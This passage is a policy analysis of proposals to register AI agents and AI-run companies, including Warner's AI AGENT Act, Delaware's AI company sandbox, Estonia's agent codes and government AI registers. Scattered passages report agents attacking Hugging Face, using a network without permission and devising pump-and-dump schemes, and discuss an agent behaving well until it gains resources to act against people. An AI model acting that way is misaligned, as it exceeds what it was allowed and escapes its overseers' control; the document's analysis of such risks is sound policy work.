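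Opening the platforms could let a malicious program pose as a helpful agent and collect people's data. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the app associated with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The register is meant to keep such programs out.

### Which agents and which platforms

The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers "custodial user agents", which are software agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition does not require the software to use AI, so a program that reorders printer ink every month could count.

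The Act does not cover an agent that deals directly with another business. The lamp retailer's agent would not need a registered provider to order stock from a factory by email, but it would if it bought the lamps through a large shopping site's agent interface. The Act also would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face, because they were in an internal test and no user had sent them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner nevertheless cited the attack when he introduced the bill.

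The draft counts a platform as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any one month of the past year. It covers social media, shopping, personal finance and AI services, so a popular chatbot might have to admit other companies' agents. The draft does not define "customer" or "subscriber", so the owner of a video site near the threshold could argue that people who watch free videos without an account are neither.

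Large platforms would have to maintain an interface through which agents could do what their users can do, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform that gave its own agent a better connection would have to offer rival agents an equivalent one. Platforms could charge a reasonable fee for heavy use, such as an agent checking a price thousands of times an hour.

### What a provider would file

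The draft requires providers to register, but not to make a separate entry for each agent. A company running agents for 3 million customers could register once. A hobbyist who runs a single agent at home would also count as a provider and would have to register before using a platform's agent interface, but would not need a large AI company to do it for them.

The draft lets the FTC decide what a registration must contain. It doesn't require a provider to name the model behind its agents, submit test results or list its users. The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, declaring that they meet its terms. The FTC or an approved certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days.

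The draft makes access depend on registration but does not make providers wait for the evaluation. A provider that registered on 1 March might therefore start using the platforms immediately, although the FTC would have until 28 August to evaluate it. This avoids the delays of licensing. However, Warner promised a registry "for trusted AI agents" in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), and a dishonest provider could operate for months based only on its own declaration. The FTC could reduce this risk by marking which entries it had evaluated, or by making access provisional until it had evaluated the provider.

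The draft doesn't require the FTC to publish a list of agent providers, so consumers might never see the entries, although CyberScoop described the draft as creating a list that people could use. The draft also directs NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status. A platform's software could use these standards to check an agent automatically, but a consumer choosing between two agents would still need a public list.

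Independent certification bodies could take over some of the FTC's work. They would publish standards at least as strict as the Act's duties and periodically assess whether agents meet those standards. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that a provider complies, so an accuser would have to produce enough evidence to overcome it.

No single provider or platform could own or control a certification body, or supply most of its revenue. But a body that got 40% of its revenue from one provider, 35% from another and 25% from a third would pass this test while depending entirely on the companies it certifies. Its checks might then be lax, as TRUSTe's were on websites' privacy policies. The FTC could require certifiers to publish how many applicants they reject, or audit a sample of their decisions.

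### What registration buys

Hadfield's proposal would impose a general duty to register agents, while Warner's draft would require registration only for using a platform's agent interface. A provider that doesn't need the interface would therefore have no reason to register. Warner's section-by-section summary describes a broader rule, under which only registered agents could access large platforms. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's web browser and act as the user, as OpenAI's Operator did when it ordered groceries.

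A provider would have to weigh a reliable connection against the duties that come with it, which in the draft include a ban on using customers' data for advertising or profiling. A company that charges a monthly subscription would lose little by accepting the ban and could gain access to every large platform. But one that sells data about its users would lose much of its income, so it might prefer to keep working through the browser. The register could then attract the more trustworthy providers and miss the others.

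Platforms could try to block browser agents, but would first have to distinguish them from human visitors. The interface would need to be much faster or more dependable than a browser for registration to become normal. Lawmakers could also require every agent to identify itself to a large platform, however it connects.

### How an agent or provider loses access

The draft gives users, platforms and the FTC different powers to stop an agent:

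| Who acts | Grounds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| User | No longer wants the agent | The user withdraws permission, and the platform may cut the agent off |
| Platform | Unregistered provider, or repeated fraudulent or malicious activity | The platform may refuse access |
| Platform | Agent fails the platform's published privacy or security standards | The platform may refuse access at once but must report its reasons to the FTC; the provider gets 14 days to fix the problem and may appeal |
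| FTC | Provider or its agent has broken the Act's duties | The FTC may remove the provider from the register |

The draft has no procedure for the FTC to suspend a provider temporarily, so in practice platforms would do most of the suspending. The platform may keep the agent out during the 14-day period, which is in square brackets because it is provisional. The FTC can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, but the draft sets no deadline for its decision. If a shopping site shut out an agent in mid-November and the FTC restored access in January, the agent's provider would have missed the Christmas season, and the site might have gained customers for its own agent.

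Platforms' reports to the FTC would be public, with personal and commercially sensitive details removed. A journalist could then notice if a platform kept refusing its competitors' agents on vague security grounds. Making the reports public would make systematic abuse easier to prove, though it would not speed up an individual appeal.

Removal from the register would be much more drastic. If the FTC removed the company with 3 million customers, none of them could use its agents through any large platform's interface. The draft leaves the procedure to the FTC and does not guarantee customers time to switch. It also leaves unclear how bad a provider's conduct must be to justify removal. One clause allows removal if any of the provider's agents has broken a duty, while another attributes agents' violations to the provider when they form "a pattern or practice". Warner's summary refers to repeat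 violations, which suggests that he does not want a provider removed for one mistaken purchase.

The FTC could also seek civil penalties. The draft would count each affected user as a separate violation, and the maximum penalty for knowingly breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If a provider sold the data of 10,000 users, the theoretical maximum would be

10,000 × $53,088 ≈ $531 million.

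A court could order far less, but a provider would worry more about such a sum than about New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation.

### The duty to act for the user

An agent would have to protect its user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause reasonably foreseeable harm. Users could not waive these protections in the terms of service.

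The draft places these duties on the agent, which has no money and cannot appear in court. The provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply. Suppose a user asks for a good hotel in New York, expecting to pay about $300 a night, and the agent books a room for $900. The agent may have broken its duty to follow the user's reasonable expectations, but a provider that had tested the agent well might not have broken any duty of its own.

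Davis Wright Tremaine uses a similar example to show that the bill does not settle who would pay. The user, the hotel, the booking site and the provider could each argue that another should bear the loss. The bill also doesn't specify when an agent's booking legally binds the user. It would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes from harming businesses and the government. Its proposals could lead to useful rules later, but Congress would be opening the platforms to agents before deciding who pays for their errors.

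The draft would also require an agent to get the user's express permission before delegating a task to another company's AI system, which would have the same duties as the agent. The wording is less clear about copies run by the same provider. If the 1,000 copies of the lamp retailer's agent all ran on one provider's computers, the provider could argue that the agent hadn't delegated anything. The draft also doesn't require the copies to share a spending limit.

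### Checking whether an agent is loyal

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that anyone can yet audit agents as well as the Act requires. A trustworthy record would have to show what an agent did and why, but developers cannot reliably show why. An agent can write out its reasoning, but the explanation may not match the process that led to its decision. When several agents interact, investigators may also be unable to trace a bad result to one of them.

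The draft's requirement is narrower than Goodman's criticism implies. It requires real-time records of an agent's actions, which the user can request, but doesn't mention the agent's reasons. A provider can log that an agent bought a lamp for $90, but the log may not show whether the agent rejected a $70 lamp because of its poor warranty or because the seller of the more expensive one paid a commission. According to Warner's section-by-section summary, the draft would allow such commissions as long as the agent did not put them ahead of its user's interests, so this problem would be common.

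An auditor could learn more from many purchases than from one. If an agent chose between similar products 10,000 times and 9,000 times picked the one that paid a commission, the provider would have to explain the pattern. An auditor would need records of the rejected options and the commissions to find such a pattern, and the draft does not explicitly require either. The draft also lets users have their records deleted, which protects their privacy but could remove evidence that a cheated seller needs. Sellers have no right to see the records even if they are kept.

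Goodman thinks governments can advance the technology by setting requirements and supporting independent auditors. She does not think the bill is too ambitious to work, but she saw its release as a discussion draft as a tacit admission that the tools were missing. Warner introduced the bill eight days after her article appeared. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version still requires auditable records and directs NIST to find or write the standards.

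An agent may also fail its user without being disloyal. Goodman points out that shoppers weigh price and quality against status, ethics and taste, and often cannot state their preferences exactly. If an agent buys a more expensive lamp because it wrongly infers that the user cares about design, the result may look like favouritism. The FTC could require agents to ask before spending more than a set amount, although an agent that asked about every purchase would save its user little time.

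Goodman also objects that the registry would be open to political pressure. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies such as the FTC. A president could therefore press the FTC to remove a provider he disliked or keep a friendly one. Because one entry controls access to every large platform's interface, an unfair decision by the FTC would have much greater consequences than one by a single platform. Congress could limit the danger by writing into the Act a requirement to publish reasons and a right to a quick appeal in court.

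### Standards for rogue agents

Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the act would direct NIST to publish, within a year, standards, guidelines and best practices for organisations. These would cover continuous monitoring, tests of agents' reliability and tamper-proof logs of their actions.

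Gottheimer wants organisations to find agents and "know exactly who's behind them", according to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*. The sponsors' account of the bill mentions no federal list of agents and no duty to file anything, although that aim could also be used to argue for a public register. NIST does not normally enforce its standards. An organisation that followed the standards might keep a private inventory of its own agents.

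Suppose a hospital searches its network and finds 60 agents, 12 of which nobody admits to running. With an inventory, the hospital could shut down those 12 and assign a responsible employee to each of the others, but it could not identify who sent an outside agent that tried to break in. Better logs and an inventory might have helped OpenAI recognise sooner that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could not have looked up the agents in that inventory.

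The two American bills could work together. NIST's standards could help a registered provider monitor its agents, and the FTC's register could help a platform recognise them. Neither would reliably identify the principal of an agent that works outside both a large platform's interface and a well-managed network. For the models that agents run on, Senator Mark Warner has a separate bill that would create a public registry of frontier models, according to his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026).

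### Estonia's agent code

The Estonian bill focuses on the person who uses an agent, whereas Warner's focuses on the company that provides it. Each private individual could have one agent with a code, and a central database would hold the codes. The agent would have no identity separate from its user's, so the bill deals only with what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity.

Estonians already have personal identification codes, which identify them in government and business records. The code is not a secret and does not prove who is using it. To log in to a bank or sign a contract, an Estonian uses a cryptographic key, stored for example on an identity card and unlocked with a PIN. An AI agent's code would likewise identify the agent without proving that whoever uses the code is that agent.

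Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company that works on digital identity, objected that an agent code without strong authentication would lower security. If a shop that previously required a proper login accepted the code alone, anyone who had seen the code could send an order in the user's name. The agent can prevent this by signing each order with its own key, as in the lamp example.

An Estonian industry association asked who would be liable for what an agent does. The agent's lack of a separate identity suggests that the user would be, but does not settle the question. If an agent bought €4,000 of plane tickets because of a fault in its software, the user might have a good claim against the software company. A database that linked the agent only to its user would not help show which company's software had failed. Ministries also refused to endorse the bill.

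Limiting each person to one agent would simplify the database, but people may want one company's agent for banking and another's for shopping. The limit also wouldn't solve the problem of copies, because 1,000 copies could all present the same code.

### What a seller could verify

| Bill | Who registers | What registration provides | What a counterparty could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Provider of the agent, including a person who runs one at home | Access to large platforms' agent interfaces | For a platform, the provider's registration and the user's permission |
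| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | No registration | Nothing about a stranger's agent from a register |
| Estonian bill | Private individual, for one agent | A code that links the agent to its user | At most, which person the code belongs to, unless the agent also authenticates itself |

Neither American bill would require all agents to be registered. Under Warner's bill, a seller on a large shopping site would have to rely on the site to check the agent and the buyer's account, because the draft gives the seller no right to query the register. A factory that took an order by email would learn nothing from the register. If the buyer were an Estonian with a registered agent, the factory could use the agent's code to find out whom to pursue for payment, but only if it could consult the database and the agent had signed the order.

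## Registering an AI system as a legal entity

Warner's register and the Estonian database would record agents that somebody else is responsible for. If the lamp retailer's agent ordered stock, the retailer would own the lamps and owe the money. Registration can also create a new legal party. A company, for example, does not exist until the state accepts its filing. After that it can own a warehouse, sign a lease and go to court in its own name, and its shareholders normally do not owe its debts.

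If AI systems could register in this way, the factory that supplied the lamps would have a contract with the new entity and would sue it for the price. The retailer might lose only the money it had put in. Cancelling the registration would also have larger effects than cancelling a car's, because it would dissolve the entity, and somebody would have to pay its creditors and distribute what was left.

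Legal personhood can include some rights without others. A company can own land but cannot vote or marry, and the proposals for AI mostly concern property, contracts and lawsuits. These proposals do not depend on whether an AI system can suffer. Some philosophers argue that AI systems with wellbeing would deserve legal rights for their own sake, which Arbel and colleagues treat as a separate moral argument. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) supports limited personhood partly because nobody can settle whether AI systems are conscious.

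### The precedent of companies

Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to sue and be sued directly. She points out that Roman law let towns and voluntary organisations own property and make contracts separately from their members. Medieval rulers revived the idea when they chartered guilds and trading companies.

Hadfield expects the difficulty of holding users responsible for AI agents to push the law towards personhood for the agents. The users may be hard to find and may not have foreseen what their agents did. Forming a company addresses similar difficulties. If 40 merchants fund a voyage without forming a company and nobody pays the sailmaker, the sailmaker has to find out who the merchants are, what they agreed among themselves and which of them authorised the purchase. Some may reasonably object that they could not have foreseen what the others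 would do. If the merchants form a company, the sailmaker can sue one party that has its own assets.

The comparison is weaker for an agent with a single user. Much of the benefit of incorporation comes from not having to trace dozens of investors, and an agent ID could easily identify one user. Hadfield's argument fits better when an agent has several funders or keeps trading long after its last instruction. She also says registration alone would not be enough. AI entities would need assets or insurance to pay claims, and the law might have to regulate their relations with users and developers, much as it imposes duties on company directors.

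### Companies that AI systems run

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people would own and AI systems would run. The owners' names would go on record when they formed it, whereas the formation papers of a Delaware or Wyoming limited liability company (LLC) need not name the owners. If the owners sold the A-corp, the sale would take effect only once the new owner was on record, as with land.

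The owner would give an AI manager the A-corp's private key. The manager could use the key to spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts, settle lawsuits and issue limited tokens to other agents. A public registry would hold the matching public keys and could show what each key permits, such as purchases of up to $10,000 in one market until a given date.

Anything an agent did with a valid key or token would legally be the A-corp's act. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted far outside the job. An A-corp could not make that argument about its agents, because they would have no legal identity apart from it.

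But Arbel and colleagues also say that without the digital certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". A bank can refuse a transfer if the signature is missing, but an agent breaking into a router by guessing its password has no reason to sign the attempt. In their example of the home internet connection, the agents use a defence contractor's network without permission. Arbel and colleagues would penalise agents that act without credentials, but a court would also need a rule for attributing unsigned acts to an A-corp, probably from its logs.

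Arbel and colleagues want the A-corp's own assets to deter harm that its owner could not foresee. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a short version of their argument, mentions agents that developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, inflating an asset's price before selling it, though no human had asked them to.

If a court takes damages from the A-corp's account, the agents running it have less money and computing power to pursue their goals. A manager that plans ahead should therefore avoid illegal acts and be careful about whom it gives access to the account. Suppose one copy of a model is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the account's key, it might let the other compare taxi fares but not buy plane tickets.

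Arbel and colleagues expect competition to remove A-corps whose managers make mistakes, because they would run out of money. The survivors should increasingly behave like single agents with consistent goals, which would provide the thick identity that is hard to establish by counting copies. This prediction comes from economic theory and can't yet be tested, because no A-corp exists.

### Werbach's three tiers

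Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, proposes a scheme with less demanding forms of registration. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, divides it into three tiers:

| Tier | What it involves | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A unique identifier for the agent | Courts and officials can identify the agent |
| Standard | A registered "legal-governance object" with defined attributes | Legal protections that encourage people to register |
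| Full | A surety bond and a Ricardian contract | Money for claims and an agreed way to resolve disputes |

A surety bond guarantees that a claimant will receive up to a fixed sum if the registrant does not pay. Werbach proposes that registrants post the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can release money when certain conditions are met. A Ricardian contract is a legal agreement that both people and software can read.

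Like incorporation, the standard tier creates something new in law, but Werbach calls it an object, not a person. Its owner can sign contracts, post the bond and appear in court, so the agent does not need those powers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) also proposes registering AI systems as "legal objects". Each would be tied to at least one identified person or company, and software would check the agent's actions against legal terms as it acted.

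Werbach proposes limited liability to attract registrants, which courts could remove in cases of abuse. But limited liability is most valuable to people whose agents are likely to cause more damage than they can pay for. If the bond were small, the scheme could attract the riskiest agents. A larger bond would reduce that danger and give the company providing it a reason to investigate the agent beforehand.

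Werbach expects the scheme to grow without government mandates. Registration would give insurers the information they need to price the risk, and the availability of insurance would lead more people to register. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require A-corps for agents that deal with the public.

### A $2 million loss

Suppose an AI entity manages the heating in blocks of flats and has $50,000. It turns off the heating on a freezing night to save fuel, and the pipes burst, causing $2 million of damage. The entity's owner did not know about the decision and has $300,000 that creditors can reach. The table leaves out legal costs.

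| Rule | Money available to the victims | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability alone | $50,000 | 2.5% |
| Owner liable for everything | $50,000 + $300,000 = $350,000 | 17.5% |
| Compulsory insurance of $1 million | $50,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,050,000 | 52.5% |
| Minimum capital of $250,000 | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| Court pierces the entity | $50,000 + $300,000 = $350,000 | 17.5% |

Making the owner liable costs nothing until something goes wrong. A large company could then pay the whole $2 million, but an owner with $300,000 would be ruined, and the victims would still lose most of their money. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which applies even without fault, could discourage people from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

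A minimum capital rule helps only if the entity still has the money when an accident happens. If burst pipes caused $2 million in damage, the entity would need that full amount to cover the loss. Requiring 1,000 such entities to set aside $2 million each would tie up $2 billion, although only a few might ever have a serious accident.

Insurance spreads the same risk at a much lower cost. If one entity in 1,000 used up its $1 million of cover each year, the average payout would be $1,000 per entity. If one in 20 did, the average would be $50,000, as much as the heating entity owns. Nobody yet has the records to tell which figure is more realistic. Insurers may also refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and courts would have to decide what "deliberate" means when an AI system made the decision.

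"Piercing the corporate veil" means that a court makes the owners pay a company's debts. Arbel and colleagues say courts can do this when the owner has put in too little money, mixed the company's assets with personal ones or used the company to hide fraud. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of reported American cases found that courts pierced the veil in about 31% of tort cases, which concern injuries and damage rather than broken contracts. If the victims had the same chance here, their average recovery would be

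$50,000 + 0.31 × $300,000 = $143,000

or about 7% of the loss. Reported cases are not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide.

A minimum capital or insurance rule can also make piercing harder. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had injured a pedestrian. The man behind the business had allegedly divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court held that he was not personally liable merely because the insurance was too small to cover the injury. If a statute set the minimum capital for an AI entity at $50,000, the heating entity's owner could argue that $50,000 was legally enough.

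The victims could sue the owner without piercing the entity if the owner had personally done something wrong, such as telling the agent to cut fuel costs whatever the consequences. Arbel and colleagues would also keep liability for anyone who negligently created a harmful system. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the accident, insurance gives the victims the best chance of payment unless the owner is rich.

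### Delaware's proposal

Delaware could be the first major test of the idea in the United States. The state was home to 68% of Fortune 500 companies in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). In July 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents (Delaware Governor's Office, *Legislative Advisory #20*, 2025). A sandbox lets companies try something under supervision and special rules.

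The resulting draft, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026 and would establish the sandbox and a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The draft has no sponsor or bill number yet. To pass, it needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators. Fasken reported on 30 November that the proposal was pending the legislature's return in January 2027.

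*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a proposed type of company, the AIC, that an AI agent would manage. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which builds law and regulation into AI systems. An AIC could own property, make contracts and go to court. Its one member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded, and the AIC would have to log its activities.

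The member would not owe the AIC's debts unless the member failed to fund it adequately or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relaying a report by Ars Technica, adds that the exceptions cover some cases where the member knew the AIC was departing from its lawful purposes. An exception that depends on knowledge could give members a reason not to read the log. A duty to review the log regularly would remove that reason.

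A committee would decide which AICs to admit. Its members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. Each AIC would have to meet a capital requirement. It would also have to tell anyone it dealt with that it was a test company the state did not endorse, and explain when the test would end and how to complain. According to Fasken, developers would have to encode guardrails before deployment. Because officials would have to approve each company before admitting it, the sandbox is closer to licensing than registration.

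Officials could suspend an AIC and ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. The state's Supreme Court hears appeals from that court, so the Chief Justice might have to withdraw from a case about a company the committee had admitted.

The sandbox would run for 30 months. According to Fasken, individual tests would generally last no more than 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Some damage might appear only after an AIC had closed, so the state could require insurance or part of the capital to stay in place for late claims.

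The member's duty to fund the AIC would also do little for victims if the member were a shell company with no money. Disclosing the people behind the member, as Arbel and colleagues would require for an A-corp, would help victims find those people but would not by itself make them liable.

### The liability shield

In October, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer's administration for documents about the plan. In his letter, he expressed concern that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. Delaware's Department of State had declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

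Law professors have raised similar concerns. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY (*‘Not putting brakes on’*) that there was no overall plan for dealing with harm from AI-run companies. Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an "overly generous liability shield" (TechRadar, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). Patibanda-Sanchez replies that Delaware is trying to define where liability falls, not to prevent it. She and Nay also point out that consumer protection and criminal law would still apply.

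Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly on the grounds that the owner still risks the whole investment. They are willing to extend owners' liability if experience shows a need. But in the heating case, limited liability would protect the owner's $300,000 at the expense of people who never chose to deal with the AIC. A supplier could at least ask for a guarantee or payment in advance, so the argument for limited liability is much stronger for contracts than for accidents.

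### Whether agents respond to losing money

A fine makes a human manager worry about money or reputation, but AI agents may not worry about anything. Arbel and colleagues answer that their argument doesn't depend on agents having feelings, only on agents choosing actions that serve their goals, including having money to spend later. However, an agent must also anticipate the loss correctly and keep its goals stable enough for the loss to matter, and current agents often fail at simpler tasks.

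Even a perfectly calculating agent may take too few precautions. Suppose frost sensors would cost the heating entity $10,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a $2 million flood from 2% to 0.5%. They would prevent an average of

0.015 × $2,000,000 = $30,000

of damage a year, so they are worth buying. But the entity cannot lose more than its $50,000. Its own average saving is

0.015 × $50,000 = $750

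and an agent concerned only with the entity's money would not buy the sensors. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment cannot take what the defendant does not have.

Insurance can restore much of the incentive. With $1 million of cover, the sensors would save the insurer an average of $15,000 a year. The insurer could reduce the premium by $12,000 for entities that installed them, which would give the agent a financial reason to do so. How much an A-corp stands to lose matters as much as whether agents respond to incentives, so its assets or insurance would have to grow with the harm it could do.

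Engineers can also prevent some harmful acts without giving the agent an incentive. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering, particularly the separation of a user's program from the server that handles its requests, can address several worries about agents, and may work better than the law's ways of disciplining human agents. For example, a bank's server can reject a payment above $100 whether or not a fine would deter the agent. This works for actions that someone has thought to restrict, but the heating agent caused the flood by doing something it had permission to do.

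### Wealth and influence

Successful A-corps could accumulate a large share of the economy, and critics worry that people would gradually lose control of it to AI systems. Arbel and colleagues respond that automation will make somebody rich anyway, quite possibly the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, and voters could keep them out of critical sectors or limit their size based on their record.

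Companies affect politics without voting. They lobby officials, and since *Citizens United* (2010), American corporations have had a constitutional right to spend money independently on election campaigns. An A-corp might claim the same right, and if the courts agreed, a legislature could not remove it by ordinary statute. For now, an A-corp's human owner would probably have to direct such spending, but an AI manager with full control of the account could spend the money without asking the owner.

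A related fear is that an agent might behave well until it had enough resources to act against people. Arbel and colleagues admit that A-corps would give agents resources, but they think agents would otherwise seek them in less visible ways. The state could see an A-corp's property and confiscate it, and other A-corps that profited from trade would have a reason to oppose any A-corp that threatened that trade. Confiscation works only if the agent keeps its money where a court can reach it, and an agent preparing to break the law could spend the money on computing power abroad before a court acted.

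Human ownership limits accumulation but is in tension with the rest of the design. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could withdraw all the profits and close the A-corp, which would give the AI manager less reason to protect the assets. They suggest that owners might let successful managers spend some of the money on their own goals. This would strengthen the incentive but give AI systems more of the economic influence that critics fear.

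### Whether ordinary companies are enough

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called Delaware's idea "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY. There is a good argument that people can already do most of what it would permit. The law professor Shawn Bayern, in work including Bayern (2016), points out that the LLC is flexible enough for a founder to create one whose operating agreement commits it to following a program's decisions. In Bayern's more radical version, the founder then leaves, and the program controls a company with no members. Critics doubt that this last step would work in many states, because their laws dissolve a company that remains without members. But an owner who wants an AI-run business can stay on as a member.

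*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* also concludes that existing business law provides most of the framework needed. Corporations must have human managers, but legal persons can manage other kinds of firm, so the article proposes letting AI systems with legal personhood manage private, noncorporate firms. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software on a blockchain.

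Ordinary liability law has also worked in some AI cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about fares, was responsible for its own statements. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI over its safeguards on 16 November 2026, following the alleged cyberattacks by its agents. Neither claimant needed the AI system to be a legal person, because a known company was responsible for it.

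Some states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho prohibited granting it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. These laws might not stop a Delaware AIC from doing business in those states, because the legal person would be the company, not the software running it. A supplier in Utah could sue the AIC just as it would sue any other Delaware company. But a Utah official might refuse to register the AIC, and a court would then have to decide whether the ban applied.

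Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez agree that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company. They see this as a reason to act, because without a suitable legal form the activity could move abroad or onto anonymous networks. An AIC would give its member more legal certainty and give the people dealing with it disclosures that an ordinary LLC does not have to make. But someone who wanted to hide an AI-run business could still choose an ordinary LLC. To cover such businesses, Delaware would have to apply the AIC's rules on logs, disclosure and capital to every company run mainly by AI, which it could do without creating a new kind of legal entity.

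## Registers of the AI that governments use

Public bodies have been listing their own AI systems for several years, while AI-run companies and federal registers of agents are still proposals. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish such lists. The US government has required its agencies to produce them since December 2020, and the UK, the Netherlands and Canada now have national ones. Auditors have compared some of these lists with the systems that agencies actually run. Nobody can yet make that kind of comparison for New York's register of developers or the EU's database of high-risk systems.

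An agency typically fills in a form for each system, giving its name, purpose, data, responsible office and any safeguards, then publishes the entry or keeps it on an internal list. A British record has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed second tier for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

In Canada's register, the border agency lists SSAName3, a name-matching tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that it uses 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. A traveller stopped because of a false match could learn from the register that the tool exists, but to challenge the decision, she would also need to know whether the tool had flagged her, how often its matches are wrong and who can correct them.

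### Four national registers

| Register | Latest count | Duty behind it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventories | 3,611 uses, for 2025 | Statute requiring a yearly inventory | Safeguards for high-impact uses, contractors' tools |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) | 125 records, April 2026 | Compulsory policy for central government | Any tools that departments have not identified |
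| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,450 descriptions, June 2026 | Largely ministries' promises to parliament | Most of the systems auditors found in 2024 |
| Canada's AI Register | 409 systems, November 2025 | Open-government commitment | Data sources, staff training, most federal bodies |

The American list counts "use cases", or applications of AI to a particular task, so one product can have several entries. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the agencies' lists. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases were in operation or being piloted. It puts growth in the total since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because they use different totals for 2024.

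Neither percentage is a reliable measure of how much more AI the government is using. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency began reporting research uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings' figures imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. Without NASA, the growth would be

(3,611 − 425) ÷ (2,130 − 18) ≈ 1.51

or about 51%, and other agencies may also have reported more thoroughly.

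The most important gap is in the information about 445 "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Agencies must describe how they tested these systems, how they monitor them, and how people can appeal the decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

Britain introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments and many associated public bodies in 2025. The government promised that by the end of that year departments would publish a record for every tool covered by the rules and identified by March. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that departments met this target. But the target excluded the associated bodies, and a department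 could meet it without identifying all its tools.

The Dutch register grew by 40% between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). By then 513 organisations had joined, but some had published nothing. Amsterdam had 69 entries, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had none.

The entries in Canada's register come from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Das and colleagues found that 24.4% of the entries, about 100 systems, do not specify their data. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) had promised information about how models were trained and how agencies deal with bias, privacy and security. The government consulted the public on improving the register between January and March 2026 and planned to report on the responses in the autumn.

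### How much the lists cover

The Netherlands has the best independent check of how complete a government's AI register is. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies which AI systems they were using or had used. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), its report, counted 433 systems, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the Dutch register.

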